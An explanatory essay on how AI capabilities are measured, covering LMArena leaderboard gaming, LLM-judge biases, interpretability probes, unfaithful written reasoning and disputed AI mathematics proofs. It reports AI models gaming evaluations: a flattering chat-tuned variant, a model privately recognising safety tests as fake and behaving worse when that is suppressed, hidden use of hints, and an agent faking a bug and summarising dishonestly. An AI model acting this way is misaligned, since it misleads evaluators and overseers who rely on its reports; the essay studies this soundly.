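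LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the entry's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter had the impression that most of the answers began by praising the user.

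When LMArena tested the released version of Maverick, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a post that ranks it 32nd. AINews reported that Meta described the experimental version as "chat optimized" and said the company often tries several variants.

The second-place rating was evidence about an experimental version that Meta's customers didn't get. That version may have been better in ways other than style, so the drop doesn't prove that it ranked higher on style alone. The drop also doesn't show that the released model was bad at other work. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models then in Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks.

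### The best of 27 entries

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 anonymous Meta models on the site in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google in the first three months of 2025. They combined records of two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. A developer could test many variants in private and make public only the one that scored best.

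This is another case of selection among attempts, with ratings in place of outputs. Suppose that 27 entries are equally good and that their ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 10 points. There is an even chance that all 27 errors stay below a limit if each has a probability of 0.5^(1/27), or about 97.5%, of doing so. That limit is about 1.95 standard errors. The highest-rated entry therefore has an even chance of being rated at least 19.5 points too high, and on average it is rated 20 points too high. Under the rating formula, a 20-point lead over an equally good model corresponds to an expected 53% of votes, when the true figure is 50%.

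Real variants differ in quality, so choosing the highest-rated one also finds a better model. If the variants' true ratings had a standard deviation of 10 points, as large as the measurement error, the highest-rated of 27 would score about 28 points above the average, and half of that lead would be real.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site by entering two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the company where most of them worked. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

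LMArena had a stronger case against a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points. The size of that gain depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ, and Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent estimates: about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 from 20. LMArena's own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. New votes do dilute the error, but launch announcements report the early rating. If that rating is 20 points too high after 1,200 votes, adding another 1,200 cuts the excess to about 10 points, and adding 10,800 instead cuts it to two.

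New votes also can't remove the advantage of picking the variant whose style voters like best, because the new voters are likely to share those tastes. LMArena argued that any sizeable gain has to come from "substantial model improvements", but the Llama 4 entry that came second may have improved mainly in its appeal to voters.

Developers can also learn those tastes from the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. They also trained three versions of a small model on different mixtures of training data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. The version trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of contests against Llama 3.1 8B, while the version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the gain did not extend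 to general knowledge. LMArena replied that a language model, rather than its voters, had judged these contests.

The site has since changed some of its rules. Since September 2025, it has marked the rating of a model it tested before release as "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. Under the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a rating listed before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every private score and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. The policy still lets a developer test several variants and withdraw a model during testing, and the site shares the variants' results only with that developer.

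### Language models as judges

Human votes are slow to collect, so researchers often have a language model choose the better answer. These judges have many of the same biases as human voters. They tend to score longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) explains. Fake references and rich formatting sway both model judges and people, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases, including a preference for assertive and flattering answers, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were susceptible to several.

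Many judges also favour answers in a certain position. Testers can catch this by running each comparison twice and swapping the order the second time. It is harder to establish that a judge favours its own writing, because its answer may be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. If a judge picks its own answers in 70% of contests and independent experts pick the same model's answers in 65%, only the five-point difference suggests bias.

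Agreement with human voters doesn't prove that a model judge is sound. ArenaHard's model-judged rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's rankings from human votes, but a judge could achieve that by sharing the voters' taste for long answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared judges' preferences with more concrete measures of models' behaviour and found no correlation.

### Where preference is the right test

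Votes measure which answers the site's visitors like best on the prompts they bring. For a wedding speech, a logo or the tone of an apology, that preference is close to the quality that matters. Style is part of the work in these cases, so adjusting for it would remove something that users want. The average vote can still mislead a particular user, since someone who likes brief answers may be better off with a model that most voters rank lower.

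Votes are also evidence of correctness when voters can check the result, for instance by running the code. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimates that better model intelligence accounts for 61% of the average user's gain in welfare, and 71% for coding. Those shares depend on his model of how users choose. For a drug dose or a contract clause, a review by an expert with time to check the answer is a better test.

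Arena no longer relies on votes alone. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks agents partly by what users do, such as downloading a file, expressing disapproval or trying again. These signals also need checking. Until September 2026, one of them, "steerability", measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit.

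## Understanding and what can be seen inside a model

The tests described so far measure a system's output. A good score doesn't settle whether the system understands its subject, and people disagree about what understanding would mean. A teacher who thinks a pupil understands fractions expects the pupil to solve problems that weren't in the exam. If models understand in the same sense, a good score on one set of tasks is a reason to trust them with related ones. Otherwise, each new kind of task needs its own test.

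### What understanding might require

Scott Alexander, who won the bet on image generators, argues on Astral Codex Ten that understanding is sufficiently deep pattern matching. A system moves from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and we call it real understanding once the patterns are as deep as those people can match. He thinks people still have far more of a certain kind of mental agency, but that this too is a difference of degree. He also suspects that models fail where people do. He says both can multiply two-digit numbers without writing out the steps, but not three-digit ones. If he is right, many failures should disappear when a model can work in stages, as a person does with pen and paper.

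Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, because meaning connects words to things outside the text. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to impersonate one of the two. It manages small talk, but when the other person asks how to fend off a bear with sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with objects. If they are right, a text-only system will fail on objects and situations that its training text doesn't describe. Questions about bears no longer test this, since the web has plenty of advice about them, and many current models also train on images.

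Gary Marcus has long held that intelligent systems need explicit models of the world, which track objects and their properties. In his reply to Alexander, he added that many mechanisms can produce the same answer. If he is right, simple failures should persist as AI models grow, and researchers who look inside them should not find a coherent model of the situation guiding the answers.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could say in a conversation of limited length. It would talk as well as a person while only looking things up, so good conversation can't prove intelligence. No real system works this way. If there were only 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, a conversation of 20 turns could go 10^60 ways, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A model that fits on ordinary computers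 and handles new conversations must therefore produce its replies by a method that needs far less storage. Block's argument still implies that two systems can give the same answers through different internal processes, and researchers can check for such differences.

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer surveyed this dispute in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023). They cite a 2022 poll of 480 language researchers, in which 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that models may have a different kind of understanding from people's, and that tests designed for people may not reveal it.

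### Correct definitions and wrong uses

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can use the concepts they define. They start from the reason exams work for people. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions expose the mistake. They call a set of such questions a *keystone*. Suppose f is someone's way of judging what counts as an example of a concept, and f* is the correct way. S is a keystone if it is a smallest set of questions for which, in people,

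f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*.

A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers every question in S correctly but its f differs from f*. The name comes from the fake villages said to have impressed visitors to Russia. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

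The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They graded the definitions themselves and accepted 94.2% of them. A model that defined a concept correctly then had to judge whether examples fit it, write an example that met set conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They misjudged about 27% of the examples, where guessing would misjudge half. The published failure rate for judging examples is 55% because it is scaled so that guessing gives 100%.

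A second experiment tested whether models' answers are consistent. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged which it was. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself in about 1.5% of cases and GPT-4o in about 32%. In a third experiment, models wrote new questions related to MMLU items they had got right, answered them, and graded their own answers. They also had to write slightly wrong answers and grade those. Their grades were wrong about 31% of the time, and o3-mini did slightly worse than average. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding, because an answer and a grade that conflict can't both be right. But a one-off error, or a "slightly wrong" answer that happened to be correct, would produce the same conflict.

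The main weakness of the study is that no people took the tests. The claim that these combinations of answers are alien to people is based on examples of odd mistakes, not a measured rate, and plenty of students can recite a definition they can't apply. Experts could also well disagree about some of the labels, such as those for psychological biases, which behavioural scientists assigned to 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Failures at rhyme may come partly from how models receive words as tokens. The researchers did test the objection that a single definition is too easy a keystone. Requiring several correct judgements as well as the definition improved later answers only modestly.

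For these models, most of them from 2024, a correct definition of a concept was a poor guide to whether they could use it. The paper also concludes that potemkins invalidate existing benchmarks as measures of understanding. Benchmark scores are still useful because, as the paper accepts, they predict how a model will do on more questions of the same kind. And a test that requires a model to use a concept doesn't rely on the model's definition of it.

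### What a probe shows

Behavioural tests can't show whether a correct answer came from a coherent picture of the problem, so researchers also look at what happens inside the model. As a network processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a particular piece of information from them. The most common kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers train the weights on labelled cases and test the probe on new ones. If it does much better than chance, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple calculation can extract.

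The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained the network to predict the next move from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and its predictions were almost always legal. Memory can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still predicted legal moves in those games.

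The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A complicated probe might work out the position itself from traces of the move list, so the researchers also tried probes on an untrained network, where the probes did much worse. At first only probes with an extra layer of calculation succeeded. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the simplest kind also worked when trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The simplest probes had failed earlier because the information was in a different form, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

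A probe can find information that the network may not use, because activations carry a great deal that is merely correlated with the input. To test whether the network used its record of the board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe read one disc as having the opposite colour, then let the rest of the network run as usual. The predicted moves changed to those that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that position. The network was therefore using its record of the board to choose moves.

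This result counts against the idea that predicting sequences can only produce surface statistics. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because nothing connects the network's record to a physical board. Othello is also a tiny world in which the list of moves determines the whole position. The network's record is coherent, but a later analysis by other researchers suggests that the network works out the board with many overlapping local rules rather than one tidy method.

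### How a model adds 36 and 59

In a large language model, researchers have no known board to look for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered short prompts. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model, using units that mostly respond to one recognisable thing each, such as a number that ends in 6. They then mapped which units affected which others in producing an answer. To check parts of the map, they suppressed units in the real model and saw whether the output changed as expected.

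For 36 plus 59, the researchers found two main routes that run in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that it must end in 5. If the estimate narrows the total to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only one of them ends in 5, so the answer is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

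The method is unusual, but it always gives the right answer if the estimate falls within the right range of ten numbers and the last digit is correct. Testers would need to try many sums to find out whether it does so for larger numbers. The circuit helps them choose which sums to try, because it suggests that errors are most likely where the estimate is poor.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

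A network can also predict well without learning the law behind its data. Keyon Vafa, who also worked on the potemkin study, led the research reported in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). His team trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' future positions very accurately. According to Newton, the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

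F = G m₁m₂ / r²

To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, the team trained it further on a few examples to output forces instead of positions, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. The program found different formulas for different samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. The network seemed to have learned ways to continue an orbit rather than a single law it could apply to a new question.

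The test shows what the network learns easily from a few new examples. It doesn't rule out some trace of the law inside the network. Predicting an orbit doesn't require the idea of force, and astronomers could predict the positions of planets from Kepler's ellipses before Newton explained them. The network may be entirely dependable for orbits like those in its training, but an engineer would have no grounds to rely on it to steer a spacecraft, because that task requires knowing the force.

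### Probes for images that were never there

Asadi and colleagues found that some image-reading models describe pictures they never received. In *Mirage Probes* (2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues asked whether something similar happens when an image is present, and whether probes can detect it. They labelled a response a mirage if the model gave the same answer in much the same words without the image, and sound if the model then said that it couldn't tell. The main experiments excluded responses that fitted neither description.

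To stop the probes from relying on a question's topic or wording, the team reworded each question four times and looked for cases where one version led to a mirage and another didn't. On these matched pairs, simple probes of the main activations in two open models were right 57% to 75% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier that used only the response text did worse on every comparison. But on the larger, unmatched set, the text classifier did better than those probes on all eight comparisons, so probes trained without matching may have detected little more than wording.

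Probes that compared the activations with and without the image scored much higher, up to 98%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because the labels also came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image. For the probes of attention, the part of a network that moves information between words, the team reported the best test score from any location in the model. Choosing the highest score from so many locations will inflate the result, as it does when choosing the best of many leaderboard entries.

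Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. Sometimes the text of a question is enough to suggest an answer, and sometimes the model forms something like a false image internally. In support, they note that mirages were easiest to detect on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions whose text alone made the right answer less likely. If they are right, removing clues from the text will prevent only the first kind of mirage. But they made no interventions, and they call their evidence correlational and the two causes a hypothesis. A hospital couldn't yet use such a probe to tell which of a model's answers ignored the scan.

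### Concepts a model uses but doesn't write

The largest set of interventions so far comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would alter the network's final activations, at the current word and later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 passages of text to get a table of numbers, J. For a new activation h, the lens then scores every word in the model's vocabulary:

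word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the model's own table for turning its final activations into words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The highest-scoring words name the concepts active at that point. The team calls the space of these concepts the J-space.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8 without writing "spider", but the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the activity for "spider" with that for "ant" and changed nothing else, the answer became 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the first swap worked only because "spider" already carries some trace of "8".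 Swapping the animal took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number.

The same paper has the clearest demonstration that a model doesn't necessarily use the information that can be read from its activations. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage with one of several tasks, and the word "Spanish" was readable in the activations for every task. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations.

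| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway, after a French sentence is added | Yes | Yes |

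A probe would have found "Spanish" in every case, and someone relying on it would have wrongly concluded that the model uses that record of the language to continue the text. The model must have another way to keep writing Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages.

Another experiment shows that only a small part of what a probe reads may affect the model's answer. The researchers built probes for the unspoken step in 90 prompts and split each probe into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside made up only about 10% to 15% of the probe by variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the part outside did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers also stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space.

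When the team suppressed the most active J-space concepts, the model could still judge grammar, classify sentiment and find answers in a passage. But it lost most of its ability to answer questions that require an unspoken step, and it became worse at translation and at writing sonnets. This is evidence against the view that a language model only strings together likely words, because some of its answers depend on concepts it has worked out but not written down. The result fits Alexander's view at least as well as Marcus's, since nobody built these concepts into the model. However, the lens lists concepts without showing how they relate. A list of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs, and Marcus says these systems are bad at keeping track of such relations.

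Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, but it also invited outside comment. Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, writes in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that he reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory. He expects the lens to help suggest what a model may be doing, but also to miss important things and produce false positives.

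### Written reasoning as evidence

The steps a reasoning model writes before it answers may not be a record of how it reached the answer, though readers naturally treat them as one. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 shows why. Claude learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but it learned to add through training that adjusted its parameters until its answers were right, and nothing in its training forces the explanation to match the method.

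People can also give inaccurate explanations of their own behavior. In the same commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the addition case to choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they didn't make after an experimenter secretly switches the options. So an inaccurate explanation isn't a sign that a system can't do the task.

Written steps can still help a model compute its answer, because the model reads its own text as it writes. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the J-space lowered GSM8K scores much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. They think the written text holds the intermediate results instead. This somewhat supports Alexander's comparison with a person who needs pen and paper. It also suggests that one could test whether a model relies on its written steps by changing a number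 in one of them and checking whether the answer changes to match.

Even steps that the model relies on can leave things out. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into questions and found that reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it. In the 2026 work, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" during some safety tests, although the model had written nothing about being tested. When the researchers suppressed those concepts, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had behaved well before. A tester who read only the output would have overestimated how safely the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

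A training experiment in the same paper shows that concepts a model doesn't write down can also improve its behaviour. The team trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about principles such as honesty whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions, on 27 cases in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had faked one. The model had to summarise progress, and a grader scored how dishonest each summary was, from 0 to 1. Training cut the average from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed the concepts that training had added, the average rose to 0.22. The model wrote no reflections during the test, so a reader could not have learned from its text why it had become more honest.

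For these reasons, a written chain of reasoning is best treated as a claim to check. In mathematics, a reader can check each step, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. An explanation of why a model recommended a treatment or rejected a loan is much harder to check. A convincing explanation can also make people more willing to accept a wrong answer, as the study with exam questions in India found.

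### How much of a model researchers can explain

A mechanism that is clear in one example may not work the same way in others. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in a set of prompts, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. When they tried similar swaps with other countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 trials worked, rising to 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may not capture how it represents them.

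Current methods clearly explain only a small part of a leading model, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much. Lindsey and colleagues said in 2025 that their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, most of them short, and that even these maps captured only a fraction of the model's calculations. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations at any layer, but this is a measure of its size rather than of how much behaviour researchers understand. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens shows almost nothing readable, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the lens itself is at fault. They also can't predict which new tasks will depend on the J-space.

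Nanda also distinguishes between finding what information a model stores and finding how it computes that information. The lens does only the first. It can show "spider" appearing in the middle layers, but not how the model got there from a mention of webs. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model can use such findings to choose better tests, such as cases where a known shortcut would fail. The findings can't yet replace the tests, because researchers haven't traced most of what determines the model's answers.

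## Solving problems nobody had solved

A proof that settles an *open problem*, one with no known solution, is strong evidence of ability even if nobody can see how the model found it. The model couldn't have memorized a solution, and guessing can't produce a long chain of valid steps, though it may give the right answer to a yes-or-no question. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics.

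Someone still has to check whether the answer is correct, whether it was already in the literature, how much people contributed, and how many attempts failed. In a 2026 lecture cited in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao complained that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures.

### Solutions that were already in print

Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician, posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution,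 and GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed.

The episode was good evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature, but no evidence that it could do new mathematics. Relevant papers are hard to find when they are scattered or use different terms for the same idea, and the person who keeps the list had missed the ones GPT-5 found. Tao thought such searches were a more immediate use for AI than solving the hardest problems.

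A new proof that uses existing ideas is harder to judge. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results on problems where, it said, the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. Human mathematicians also build on each other's ideas, and the borrowing doesn't invalidate the proofs, but it does mean that less of the achievement belongs to the model. Adamczewski and Bloom add that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to a known method.

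### What a proof checked in Lean guarantees

Experts can take months to check a major proof by reading it. A proof written in Lean is computer code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so a fluent but faulty argument won't pass.

The guarantee covers only the statement in the code, which may not be the question people meant to ask. For example, the answer to part of Erdős problem 741 depends on what "density" means. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and that it is still open under a third.

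Through dishonesty or carelessness, a proof could also assume its conclusion as an axiom or redefine a term so that the statement becomes trivial. Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean, blocks both. It compares the statement and its definitions with a trusted copy and allows only axioms the tester permits.

A valid Lean proof does not show that an accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), a user gives ChatGPT a bad argument for a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When the user asks for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT uses the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produces a valid proof. Someone who took the Lean proof as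 a check on the written argument would have accepted a false argument.

### The Navier-Stokes proof and the 722 manuscripts

The same problem affects OpenAI's best-known result. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an unreleased model had proved that a smooth flow can break down, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can speed up without limit in a finite time. The model's agents finished the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

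Bastounis and colleagues found that the code doesn't follow the paper. For instance, to bound one function, the paper needs information about four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the code needs five, so the code's result is weaker. Another estimate differs in both its bound and its argument. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the paper is correct. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The theorem therefore has strong support, but experts still have to check the written argument line by line. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it.

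On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These numbers don't give an error rate, because nobody could have read most of the papers in a day. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

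Three more claims followed. OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. That result is half of another Millennium problem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also published a paper on Navier-Stokes flow without an outside force. The table shows how far outsiders had checked all five claims as of the latest reports, from November and early December 2026. The Yang-Mills entry comes from Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, and the last entry comes from Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026).

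| Claim | Lean proof | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Navier-Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | Complete | Mathematicians believe the theorem, but the paper and the code differ |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | About 42% of main results | Piecemeal; most papers await expert review |
| Yang-Mills theory is sound (OpenAI) | About 1 million lines | Five physicists convened by OpenAI agreed that the code matches the problem; they don't claim to fully understand the unpublished written proof |
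| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | 17 million lines | Lean specialists certified the statement and the proof |
| Navier-Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | Depends on a numerical certificate not yet released | None reported |

The Riemann proof has had the most thorough check. Its statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, then accepted the proof, so any remaining error must have escaped all of them.

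International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the delay doesn't suggest that anyone has found a mistake.

### How much people contributed

Alpöge says he chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps, including the length of a chain of transformations. He admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

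By this account, Claude did mathematics that Alpöge couldn't have dictated to it, though Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude. The account can't show whether Claude would have found the approach alone, and choosing it may have been the decisive step. A fairer test would give the same model the problem many times without a suggested approach and count how often it chose a workable one.

OpenAI's staff also guided the agents that worked on Navier-Stokes. Their guidance determined where the agents searched, but it didn't supply the proof. The staff told some groups of agents to look for a proof and others to look for a disproof. When agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier-Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them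 with the others.

The staff had started after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and knowing that a problem is within reach makes it easier to solve. The rumour came from the work of Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of Claude and Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, and that he says he got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. But it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Outsiders can't settle this without access to the training data.

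### The attempts that failed

OpenAI claimed that each of its ten results in August had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. OpenAI disclosed more about the October manuscripts. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each of the 372 groups of results answers one problem, OpenAI published answers to about 9% of them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well, which would show what kinds of mathematics are hard for the model.

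Epoch AI designed its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark to record every failure. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026. If a person solved any one of them, the solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help or internet access. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

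A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models tested (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. That difference alone could easily be luck. If Astra and one of the others were equally able and solved two conjectures between them, Astra would have solved both about a quarter of the time. But Epoch AI gave Astra eight more attempts at those two conjectures, and it succeeded every time.

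Across all its attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures. One of them, from 1931, concerns how tightly whole numbers can be packed if no two groups of them may have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. In two of four attempts, Astra found that they can be packed more tightly than Erdős had conjectured. It solved each of two other conjectures in one of three attempts. It failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures. Astra was therefore dependable on two problems, erratic on three and unsuccessful on the rest, but its score of 3% doesn't show these differences.

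The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. Announcing the five solutions without mentioning the failures would have made Astra seem far more capable and much cheaper to use.

The benchmark may also underrate the models, because they have to write their proofs in Lean. In May, another OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem with an 18-page written proof, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of the extra work was deriving a known result that Lean's library lacked. A model could find a correct argument and still run out of money before finishing the code.

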